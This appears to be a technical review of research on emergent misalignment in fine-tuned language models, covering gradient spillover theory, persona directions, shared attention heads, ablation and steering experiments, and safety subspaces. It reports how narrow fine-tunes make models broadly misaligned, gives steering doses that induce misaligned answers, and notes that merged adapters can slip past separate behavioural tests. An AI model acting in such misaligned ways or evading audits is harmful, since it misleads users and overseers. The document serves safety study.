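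Real networks are not linear in their weights. Their gradients change direction as the weights move, so the update can leave T, and J(x)ᵀτ only approximates the change in output. Awasthi and colleagues assume that the gradients change at a limited rate and that the edit is small. Under these assumptions, the part of the update outside T is at most proportional to ‖r‖², while the part inside is proportional to ‖r‖. The average squared error of the linear approximation is at most proportional to ‖τ‖⁴, while the spillover itself scales with ‖τ‖². For a small enough edit, both errors are minor, and the spillover loss is at least a constant times γ²‖r‖²/σ².

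Earlier theorists used this setting, known as lazy training, in which the weights move only slightly, to show that training converges and to explain why large networks generalize. Awasthi and colleagues use it to show that an unwanted change has to happen.

### Two orthogonal updates that move the same output

Let f(x) = θ·x, with two weights, so that J(x) = x. One fine-tune raises the output on the input (1, 0) by 1, and another, starting from the same weights, raises the output on (0, 1) by 1. Gradient descent produces the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. Neither update changes the output on the other's training input, so a test on those two inputs would show no interference.

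Neither fine-tune trained on the input (0.6, 0.8). The first update raises the model's output on it by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, so the spillover losses are ½(0.6)² = 0.18 and ½(0.8)² = 0.32. The theorem's bound equals the loss in both cases. For the first update, T is the line through (1, 0), γ² is 0.36, and both ‖r‖ and σ are 1, so the bound is 0.18.

If this output were a harmfulness score for an answer about poetry, each update would raise the score, and adding both would raise it by 1.4. Orthogonal updates can therefore push the same off-domain output in the same direction.

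The example also shows why the bound gets weaker with more data. Suppose one fine-tune trains on both inputs at once. T is now the whole plane, which includes the direction (0.8, −0.6), and moving the weights in that direction leaves the output on (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. So γ and the bound are both zero, although the actual spillover loss is ½(1.4)² = 0.98. Each new example adds directions to T, and γ depends only on the least disruptive of them. A small γ therefore isn't evidence of containment, since the theorem gives only a lower bound on spillover.

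### Overlap, distance and movement

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model, a two-layer network and a small network with one attention layer, the component transformers use to combine information from different positions. They pre-trained each model on 5,000 samples from two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on 8 to 100 examples from A with shifted labels. They measured how much the outputs on B changed, averaged over 40 trials.

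In one set of experiments, the inputs in each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions A and B shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the mean squared change on B rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The tangent-space overlap computed from the gradients rose along with these changes.

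The researchers also penalized movement away from the pre-trained weights. In the attention model, the penalty substantially reduced total movement, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* describes a similar pattern in the loss of broad capabilities, where narrow fine-tunes that move the weights by comparable distances can generalize very differently.

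The remaining experiments tested whether inputs far from the training data are safer. Both populations had the same mean, but the researchers increased the variance of B, which moved its inputs farther from the fine-tuning examples on average. Spillover increased, as it must in the linear model, because K is the covariance matrix of B's inputs and multiplying the variance by c multiplies γ² by c.

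This shows that distance alone does not protect an input, but the distance here was of a rather special kind. The inputs in B were farther away because they were larger, and a linear model responds more strongly to larger inputs. The subspace experiments suggest that similarity in direction matters a great deal, since spillover rose as A and B shared more directions.

In language models, a different measure of distance does predict where misalignment appears. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured the cosine distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average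 rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

That correlation probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Many other layers did show the same pattern, however. In three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the effect.

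Their result fits the theorem better than it might seem to. For a single layer with weight matrix W, the gradient of an output on prompt x is g(x)a(x)ᵀ, where a(x) is the activation entering the layer and g(x) is the sensitivity of the output to what the layer writes. The inner product of the gradients on two prompts is then

(g(x)·g(x′)) (a(x)·a(x′)).

Similar activations make the second factor large, so distance in activation space measures part of what determines spillover. Raw input distance can miss this part. An auditor should not assume that a poetry question is far from medical training data just because its words are different.

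### How much of this carries over to language models

The theorem covers training on squared error with few examples and little movement of the weights, and the models in the experiments are tiny. The proof is for gradient descent, but the experiments used Adam, a more elaborate optimizer that is standard for language models. Awasthi and colleagues offer their theory as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment and say it needs more detailed study in real language models.

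The theorem assumes that the gradients of all the outputs are linearly independent, which is impossible when a model has more outputs than weights. A language model produces a score for every word in its vocabulary at every position in an answer. With 100-token answers and a vocabulary of 100,000, a dataset of 6,000 examples involves 60 billion outputs, too many for a model with 14 billion weights. One could apply the theorem to a few examples, or to a summary such as the total log-probability of each answer, but the bound may then be too weak to be useful.

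Squared error is easier to replace, for example with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* uses it to measure the change in a language model's answers. For a small update τ, the average divergence is approximately ½τᵀFτ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F averages products of log-probability gradients, much as K averages products of output gradients. The spillover loss therefore has the same form and depends on how the update lines up with the gradients on the inputs of interest.

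The same paper explains how an update can start out orthogonal to the directions that affect safety and still end up moving the weights along them. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, and only b affects safety. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a(1 + b). The gradient with respect to b is −a, which is zero at the start, so training first moves only a. Once a has moved, that gradient is no longer zero, and b moves too. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, so a safety loss of ½b² has grown to about t⁴/8. LoRA has a similar structure, since the matrix A receives no gradient until B has moved away from zero.

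The paper proves this fourth-power growth for any model whose fine-tuning loss bends the path toward the sensitive directions strongly enough. It calls the resulting damage inevitable, but that depends on the condition holding, and the researchers did not measure the bending in a language model because doing so would take too much compute. Their simpler overlap score distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones in full fine-tuning but did not clearly track harm in LoRA fine-tunes. This gap is significant because the standard model organisms are LoRA adapters. In one LoRA run, training on risky financial advice raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 4.71 on a scale of 1 to 5.

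Whether fine-tuning a language model counts as a small weight change depends on the training. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that a penalty on distance from the original weights keeps the model close to its linear approximation. They also note earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does not always keep the model close to this approximation. The same kind of penalty failed to stop spillover in Awasthi and colleagues' experiments. A developer who uses it to keep a fine-tune contained also moves the model closer to the conditions under which the theorem applies.

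Over a single training step, much less has to be assumed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland for the effect of training on a prompt x with answer y. On another prompt x′, the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens change by

−η·A(x′)·N(x′, x)·G(x, y),

plus an error of order η², where η is the learning rate. G is the error signal from the training example, N contains the inner products of the gradients on the two prompts, and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. The formula doesn't require squared error, and training on x affects x′ only through N. This makes it possible to measure, before any training, whether a first step on insecure code would push unrelated answers toward misalignment.

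### The first training step on insecure code

Nadaf made this measurement in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each test prompt unrelated to the training data, he chose one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, both written by model organisms. The misalignment margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. He then computed the first step that Adam would take on a dataset, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The product of this step and the margin's gradient is the rate at which the margin would begin to rise. This product is again τᵀJ(x), with the margin as the output.

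Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as educational material. The step on insecure code raised the margin more in 69% of the 75 prompt clusters. Chance is a poor explanation for this difference (p ≈ 0.0001), but the difference was small, at about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. So the user's stated reason for wanting the code affects how strongly the first step pushes the model toward misalignment, but most of that push comes from something else.

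The first step also predicted which prompts would move later. Nadaf fine-tuned on each dataset with three random seeds and measured the margins at six points up to step 375. The correlation between a cluster's first-step value and its later movement was between 0.77 and 0.80. Most of the movement came early. On insecure code, the average margin had risen 37.4 by step 20 and 39.5 by the end of training.

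However, the first-step values for one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well, and the educational data also raised the average margin, by 35.0. The correlation therefore mostly identifies prompts whose answers are easy to shift with any fine-tuning. It supports the claim that gradients at the starting weights determine which prompts the spillover affects, but it does little to explain what makes the spillover harmful.

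The results for other data make this clearer. The table gives the average cosine between each direction and the gradient of the margin, so differences in length don't affect the comparison.

| Direction in weight space | Cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, framed as educational | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
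| First step on benign chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with answers mismatched to prompts | 0.0317 |
| Finished updates of the medical, financial and sports organisms | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The cosines are small, but the one for insecure code is still thousands of times larger than a random direction gives. All the steps on real text push toward misaligned answers, and harmless chat pushes harder than insecure code does. Nadaf does not know why they all push this way. As a result, an auditor can't identify dangerous data from the size of the cosine, and can see the small effect of framing only when everything else about the data stays the same.

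The finished organisms fit the first-step account less well. Although these models give misaligned answers, their updates align with the margin gradient five to seven times less than the first step on insecure code does, and less than a step on benign chat does. The comparison isn't exact, because they trained on advice rather than code. A large update can also raise the margin substantially even if it lies mostly in other directions. Still, gradients at the starting weights describe the beginning of training, and Nadaf did not track how the direction of the updates changed afterwards.

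The difference in margins also did not show up in the models' sampled answers, where insecure code produced no more misalignment than the educational version. One likely reason is that the margins started very low. Before training, the aligned answer was ahead by about 79 on average, so a rise of 35 to 40 in the margin still left it well ahead on a typical prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore make misaligned answers much more probable before sampling detects much change.

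An independent check only partly supports this. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients on 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with gradients on harmful answers from models that had trained on the insecure code. It measured how often a random insecure example aligned better with the harmful answers than a random secure one did, where 50% is chance. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the figure was 55.2% in the original model and 60.4% in the fine-tuned version. For Mistral-Small-24B, it was 43.1% in the original and 86.5% in the fine-tuned version.

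Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link appears only after a model has become misaligned. Their method is less sensitive than Nadaf's because it compresses the gradients, uses only the last four layers and does not compare the same code under two framings. The Qwen figure of 55.2% is consistent with a weak link before training, and Nadaf found only a weak one. But in the original Mistral model, secure code aligned better with the harmful answers than insecure code did, so the first-step effect may not extend beyond Qwen.

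## Different fine-tunes shift activations in a shared direction

Gradients at the starting weights describe only how training begins, so researchers compare activations to find out what finished fine-tunes have in common. Two fine-tunes whose weights look unrelated can still have similar activations, because many different weight changes can add the same vector to the residual stream.

### How to compute a misalignment direction

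A misalignment direction is the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. The model reads an answer, and they average its residual stream at a given layer over all the words of that answer. This gives one vector per answer, h̄ᵢᵐ for the misaligned answer to prompt i and h̄ᵢᵃ for the aligned one. The direction at that layer is

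v = (1/50) Σᵢ (h̄ᵢᵐ − h̄ᵢᵃ),

which they rescale to length 1 and write as v̂. Because the averaging happens within each answer first, long answers don't count for more than short ones.

Two operations test whether the direction affects behavior. Ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies along it:

h → h − (v̂·h)v̂.

Steering adds to that part:

h → h + αs·v̂,

where s is the typical length of an activation at that layer and α is the dose. If misalignment disappears under ablation, the model was relying on the direction. If steering makes a well-behaved model misaligned, the direction is enough to cause misalignment. Both tests need a control with a random direction, since any large disturbance of the activations can change what a model writes.

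The direction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of answers, so it may partly encode content or style, as Haseeb and Tahir warn. The activation shift is the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same text. It doesn't depend on a choice of good and bad answers, but it includes every change that fine-tuning made, harmful or not.

### A persona subspace in the untouched model

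Nadaf looked for a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote neutral answers to questions about medicine, finance, sports and code, and Nadaf then fed each answer back to it twice. The instructions before the conversation described the writer as dangerously reckless the first time and as cautious the second. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

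Each field had 12 pairs of descriptions, and Nadaf recorded 24 layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per field. He kept the four directions that best summarize them, and these span the field's persona subspace. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/4,

where the norm sums the squares of all the entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space overlap by 4/5,120 on average, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces of the four fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, and no pair fell below 0.479.

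The comparison with chance makes this overlap look more remarkable than it is. Nadaf contrasted reckless with cautious writers in every field, so a model that represents recklessness in roughly one way would produce a high overlap even if fine-tuning never used that representation. Contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped even more across fields, at 0.801. But the persona subspace is mostly distinct from the style subspace, since only 18% of it lay inside the style subspace when Nadaf combined the four fields, and only 10% lay inside a subspace built from contrasts in topic. Even before fine-tuning, the model therefore has a representation of reckless authorship that works across subjects.

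### Do separately trained organisms converge?

Nadaf next measured the activation shifts of the published medical, financial and sports organisms. After removing a common component, he scored how closely the shifts agreed in direction. The score was 0.90 and stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across the 24 layers. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11 after the same processing.

Random adapters are a weak control because harmless fine-tunes of one model also have a lot in common. Adapters trained on good advice would be the right comparison. In another experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned one model on bad data from all four fields and another on benign data of the same size and spread. The log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose by 128.2 in the first model and by 115.2 in the second, yet the judge found 26.9% of the first model's answers misaligned and only 1.0% of the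 second's. Most of the increase was therefore common to good and bad training, and only a small remainder was associated with the harmful behavior. The 0.90 could likewise come mostly from changes that good and bad training share.

Transferring an intervention from one fine-tune to another tests for a shared direction better than comparing angles does. Drake and Eberstadt describe a 2025 experiment in which Anna Soligo and colleagues took a direction from one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and ablated it from two others. According to Haseeb and Tahir, this suppressed misaligned behavior across models, which suggests that the fine-tunes relied on much the same direction.

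### Three shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the organisms also use the same components. Each attention layer in a transformer contains parallel units called heads, which copy information between positions in the text and write the result to the residual stream. The researchers trained medical, financial and sports organisms from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model with 36 layers and 16 heads per layer. They copied the output of one head at a time from an organism into the original model and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 toward that organism's misalignment direction.

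Of the 368 heads to test before that layer, three ranked among the top five in all three organisms, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 5 × (5/368)², or about 0.001.

The three rankings are less independent than this calculation assumes. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical organism wrote. They also ranked heads only in the harmful organisms, so some of the shared heads may be ones that any fine-tune on advice would change.

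A second experiment measured the effect on behavior. While each organism wrote its answers, the researchers replaced the output of its own top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Share of answers misaligned | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism unchanged | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
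| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

In each organism, the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets, and the answers were no less coherent. The effect was large in finance and sports and smaller in medicine. The test used only nine prompts with 16 answers each, so the exact percentages could change considerably with other prompts.

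The researchers also swapped outputs between organisms at the three shared heads. They measured how strongly the receiving model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one. With the original model's output as the baseline, another organism's output produced between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving organism's own output. In the sports organism, the financial organism's outputs worked about as well as its own. The heads are therefore at least partly interchangeable, although the models didn't write new answers in this test.

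The experiment identifies heads that the misbehavior passes through, which are not necessarily where the fine-tunes stored it. A head can pass on a change that an adapter made several layers earlier, and replacing the head's output would still block that change. The misbehavior can therefore pass through the same heads in different fine-tunes even when their weight changes differ.

### Removing and adding the persona directions

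Nadaf tested whether misalignment depends on directions that exist before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning any models, he saved up to four persona directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while ablating these directions from its activations at every step. Ablation also blocks the gradient along these directions, so the model could not learn to use them at those layers. He turned the ablation off before testing the model.

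Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf ablated the persona directions during training, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned. Ablating a random subspace of the same dimension instead gave a rate of 27.5%. When he trained on the sports data, ablating the persona directions lowered the rate from 25.9% to 0.0%. The result was the same when he first removed the persona directions' overlap with the direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, which suggests that ablation didn't work by disrupting that character.

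But the ablated model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it had been trained to give, which fell from 90.2% of its answers to finance questions to zero. Because the ablation prevented both the narrow and the broad behavior, the result doesn't show whether bad financial advice can exist without broad misalignment. The ablation may have removed misalignment, or it may have removed the model's ability to take on any bad character. Nadaf couldn't tell which, partly because he scored the narrow and broad behavior on the same alignment scale, so an intervention that made every answer look better would lower both measured rates of misbehavior.

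The random control is also a weaker test than it looks. It removes the same number of directions, but the model's activations lie much more along the persona directions than along random ones, so ablating the persona directions removes more information. A fairer control would remove other directions that the model uses equally heavily.

Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with insecure code, using LoRA and a direction computed from misaligned and aligned answers. Across three training runs, ablating this direction during training left 0.8% to 1.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% for a random direction. They say the narrow behavior survived, because 8.0% of the model's coherent code was still insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. But neither figure shows that the model had learned much, because in a related experiment even a model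 they fully fine-tuned on secure code wrote insecure code 13.7% of the time.

Ablation is less effective once a model is already misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a finished organism as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about a third, while a random subspace left it at 28.2%. The organism may have other routes to misaligned answers, or ablation at this stage may be a weaker operation. (Keeping the directions out of the weight updates, instead of the activations, had almost no effect.)

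Adding the leading persona direction to the untouched model had a strong effect that depended steeply on the dose:

| Dose α, as a fraction of typical activation length | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% |

At these doses, at least 98% of the answers remained coherent, and the highest misalignment rate exceeded that of the fine-tuned model. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any of these doses. At a dose of 0.5, however, fewer than 5% of the model's answers were coherent.

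Nadaf derived this direction from descriptions of a reckless writer, so it isn't very surprising that adding it makes a model write recklessly. The result matters because the ablation experiment showed that the directions that can produce misalignment in the original model were also necessary for the fine-tune to become misaligned.

### A transplant between models

Drake and Eberstadt took directions from models misaligned by training on insecure code and added them to models that shared only pretraining with the source. In one case, they added a direction from a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model to the raw pre-trained model. Across three training runs, the transplanted directions made 2.83% of all answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth run because it produced only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction.

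The increase is small but hard to attribute to the choice of questions. The direction came from answers to the same eight questions used for testing, so the researchers also tried 20 new questions on the raw model. On these, the transplanted direction produced 6.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with no steering. The receiving models had no harmful fine-tuning, so the transplanted direction must have acted on something they already contained.

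The ablation experiment used a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from the most effective group of layers reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the misalignment direction from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

### Evidence against one universal direction

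Drake and Eberstadt found that the medical model's misalignment fell substantially only when they ablated that model's own direction. Ablating the insecure-code direction did not help, which suggests that these fine-tunes do not all rely on a single direction.

Their geometric comparison gave a similar result. They computed misalignment directions from fine-tunes on code, medical advice, financial advice and extreme sports. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. To correct for this, they whitened the activations, rescaling them so that ordinary variation is about the same in every direction. The cosine between the code and medical directions was then 0.27. The other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12, which is very low, though above the level for a direction unrelated to misalignment. The correction lowered the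 cosine between the financial advice and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Noise doesn't explain the low values, because repeated training runs on the same insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

This result can be consistent with Nadaf's 0.90 because the two studies measured different things. Nadaf compared the total shift that each adapter causes, including any effect common to all fine-tuning on advice. Drake and Eberstadt compared what separates misaligned from aligned answers within each fine-tune. Organisms could share a large overall shift and still differ in the part that makes particular answers harmful. The studies also used different model sizes and, for three of the four datasets, different training methods. Either way, an index of 0.90 doesn't mean that the misalignment directions themselves are nearly identical.

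Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector without using a misaligned fine-tune. Following a procedure by Runjin Chen and colleagues, they contrasted the untouched model's answers when instructed to be evil with its answers when instructed to be ethical. Adding this vector to the untouched model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned. Adding the direction from the insecure-code fine-tune at the same strength produced no misaligned answers in 800. Ablating the persona vector from the medical model did not reduce its misalignment rate, which was 21.0% before ablation and 27.3% after. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced the rate to 10.1%.

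So a direction can be sufficient to cause misalignment without being the one a given fine-tune uses. A weakness of the negative result is that the best layers for ablating the persona vector were at the very end of the network, where little computation remains to be affected. Ablating it at every layer lowered misalignment to 7.6%, but only 26% of the answers were then coherent prose.

#### Steering away during training

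Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, as a developer who knows the direction might try, and the finished models were more misaligned. In Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment rose from 19.2% to 28.4% on average over three runs, and in the 7B model it rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting random directions of the same length lowered misalignment, to 12.0% in the larger model.

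The researchers suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. If fitting the medical data requires an amount c along the direction and the researchers subtract s, the weights must supply c + s for the later layers to receive c. When the subtraction stops after training, the later layers receive c + s. Ablation instead sets the amount to zero whatever the weights supply, so supplying more does not improve the fit.

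If this explanation is right, the result is evidence that the medical fine-tune does use the direction. It is stronger evidence that pushing a model away from one known direction is not a safe remedy than that there is no shared direction.

#### Different clusters and different misbehaviors

In a draft preprint on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared six steering vectors from misaligned fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and found three clusters. The vectors from two medical fine-tunes by different research groups had a cosine similarity of 0.853, and those from the finance and sports fine-tunes had a similarity of 0.746. The third cluster contained the vectors from fine-tunes on profanity and on malicious data. The average directions of this cluster and the medical cluster were 100° apart, which is close to orthogonal.

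Hunter concludes that the clusters are independent mechanisms, but the draft can't support this, and elsewhere it describes a dominant component shared by the vectors. Hunter trained both models in the last cluster, so differences in training procedure may explain some of its distance from the others. They can't easily explain the gap between medicine and the finance and sports pair, because one group trained a model of each kind with the same general approach. The profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective at steering the advice models, while vectors from the advice models were only 12% to 15% effective at steering the profanity and malicious models. Nearly orthogonal activation directions can therefore affect some of the same behavior, so even comparing activations can miss a functional connection.

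Behavior varies too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They tested each fine-tuned model only on questions outside its training dataset's domain. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the worst possible change, and negative values mean improvement.

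Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one misbehavior. The largest difference within each pair had a median of 0.28, about four times what random variation in the test questions would produce. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code caused no misaligned answers to these questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

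Many of these pairs involve different starting models, so the training data can't account for all the variation. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Different misbehaviors could partly share a mechanism, with one common shift combining with changes specific to each dataset. But a measurement along one direction would give a single number, and an auditor could not determine from it whether a model had become deceptive or discriminatory.

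Drake and Eberstadt describe the misalignment persona as a partly shared subspace, which fits the evidence better than either a single direction or fully independent directions. The amount of overlap between fine-tunes seems to depend on the model, the training data and how researchers measure it.

### Separate updates can feed a shared mechanism

If different fine-tunes shift activations in even partly similar directions, separate weight changes are weaker evidence that misbehavior is contained. Suppose one adapter changes only layer 10 of a model and another changes only layer 20. They change no weights in common, so the inner product of their updates is zero. Both can still add the same vector to the residual stream, which feeds into every later layer. If that vector lies along a persona direction, both adapters push the model toward the same broad misalignment.

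For LoRA adapters in the same layers, the r/d derivation also gives reason to expect small cosines between their weight updates, even when the adapters have similar effects. A direct demonstration would measure the cosines between several model organisms' weight updates and show that the same activation intervention suppresses misalignment in all of them. The experiments on shared heads and activation shifts provide the evidence for a shared intervention.

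Subtracting the medical adapter restores the original behavior but doesn't remove the shared persona directions, which the model had before fine-tuning. A later fine-tune on another subject can shift activations along them again.

Merging adapters that seem harmless on their own could also produce a misaligned model. In Nadaf's steering experiment, a dose of 0.15 made 0.3% of answers misaligned, and doubling the dose raised that to 45.4%. If two adapters each shifted activations by the equivalent of 0.15, a behavioral test would find almost nothing wrong with either one. But if their shifts added, the merged model would give misaligned answers almost half the time.

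Real shifts may not add in this way. When Nadaf added together four adapters trained on bad data from different fields, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose by less than it had with three of the four adapters alone. Adapters that share a mechanism can evidently interfere with one another, so a developer can't predict a merged model's misalignment by testing each adapter separately.

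## Attempts to isolate misalignment in the weights

If models fine-tuned on different subjects become misaligned through a partly shared mechanism, that mechanism might lie in an identifiable part of the weights. A developer could then remove that part and keep the rest of the fine-tune. Researchers have looked for such a part among directions in weight space and individual weights, with conflicting results.

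### Projecting updates onto safety subspaces

Alignment training changes a base model's weights from W₀ to W_A so that it refuses harmful requests more often. Several proposed defenses treat the main directions of the difference, W_A − W₀, as a safety subspace that later fine-tuning should avoid. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether these directions are specific to safety, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They repeated the tests with a second candidate subspace, taken from base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

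For each weight matrix, they apply singular value decomposition to the difference and keep the k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. The product P = UUᵀ then projects onto the subspace. A later fine-tuning update Δ splits into a parallel part, PΔ, and an orthogonal part, (I − P)Δ. Adding only one part back to the aligned model shows what that part does. The energy-kept ratio,

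‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖²,

is the share of the update's squared size that lies in the subspace. For example, if the update is a single column (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the parallel part is (3, 0) and the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. For both updates, the share of the update's energy in the subspace rose linearly as the researchers added directions, and random subspaces gave the same result. The harmful update therefore did not have the unusually large share that would be expected if the subspace were specific to safety.

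The strongest directions had more effect than random ones with equal energy, but this was true for both kinds of training. Keeping the part of the update parallel to the strongest directions gave better accuracy after mathematics training and more harmful answers after harmful training. The advantage was sometimes small or absent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping the part of the update along three quarters of the directions gave a score of 1.90 for the strongest directions, 1.92 for directions picked at random from the same decomposition, and 1.83 for directions from a random matrix.

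Developers are more likely to face a useful dataset that contains some harmful examples, so the researchers also trained on a mixture in which 20% of the data was harmful. They then removed the strongest alignment directions, the supposed safety subspace, from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematical accuracy fell faster. When they compared the useful, harmful and safety updates in pairs, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar.

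Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that no linear subspace isolates it. Their projections support a narrower conclusion, because singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the weights changed along them, so a direction with a small change but a large effect on safety would rank low. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* reports some success in full fine-tuning with directions chosen by how sensitive safety behavior is to changes along them. Another limitation is that the harmfulness score measures compliance with harmful requests, so it may miss emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to harmless questions.

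### Keeping the persona directions out of the weights

Nadaf tested emergent misalignment directly. Ablating the persona directions from the activations during training had prevented it, so he tried the equivalent operation on the weights. In each layer, the attention part and the MLP part both end in a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Nadaf trained only these two matrices and filtered their gradient G at every step:

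G → (I − P)G,

where P now projects onto the persona subspace. Neither matrix could learn to write more along the persona directions.

The filter had no visible effect on broad misalignment, which was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it. The model also learned most of the narrow behavior. It gave the bad advice it had been trained on in 81.9% of its answers, compared with 90.2% after ordinary training.

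Nadaf also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the part of the gradient along the persona directions. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time and the trained bad advice 50.7% of the time. Updates along the persona directions can therefore produce broad misalignment, but updates along all the other directions can produce more. Blocking updates along some directions achieves little if training can produce misalignment through others.

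A plausible explanation is that later layers recreate the persona direction. Suppose an adapter writes along a direction u that is perpendicular to a persona direction v, and the original weights of a later layer convert u into v. The update passes the filter, but the activations still shift along v. Activation ablation would remove that shift because it removes v from the stream whatever its source. However, the two experiments are not exactly comparable, because the activation experiment used adapters on seven kinds of matrix instead of two.

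Editing finished models worked no better. In one experiment, Nadaf subtracted the component along the persona directions from the updates of the three published organisms. This component made up 0.3% of the update's squared size. Removing it did not reduce broad misalignment in any of the three, and in one organism it weakened the narrow behavior more than the broad behavior.

Nadaf also tried to remove a model's standing tendency to misbehave without removing its ability to depict a bad author on request. The ability declined at least as much as the tendency, although the measurement was too imprecise to rule out a modest selective effect. Another edit stopped the writing matrices from outputting along the persona directions at all, but steering brought the misbehavior back at the same dose as in an unedited model. Nadaf evaluated these edits by changes in log-probabilities and did not have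 a judge score the edited models' answers.

### Why a small component can have a large effect

Nadaf attributes the failed subtraction to the component's small size. The component made up only 0.3% of the update's squared size, so removing it was like removing a small random piece of the update. But size alone can't explain why removing it had no effect.

A small update τ changes the output on input x by approximately τᵀJ(x). Suppose τ is 100 units long and one component has 0.3% of its squared length, an energy ratio of 0.003. That component is √0.003 × 100, or about 5.5, units long. Removing it removes the entire effect if it lies along J(x) and the rest of τ is perpendicular to J(x), but with the same energy ratio, removing it changes nothing if it is the part perpendicular to J(x).

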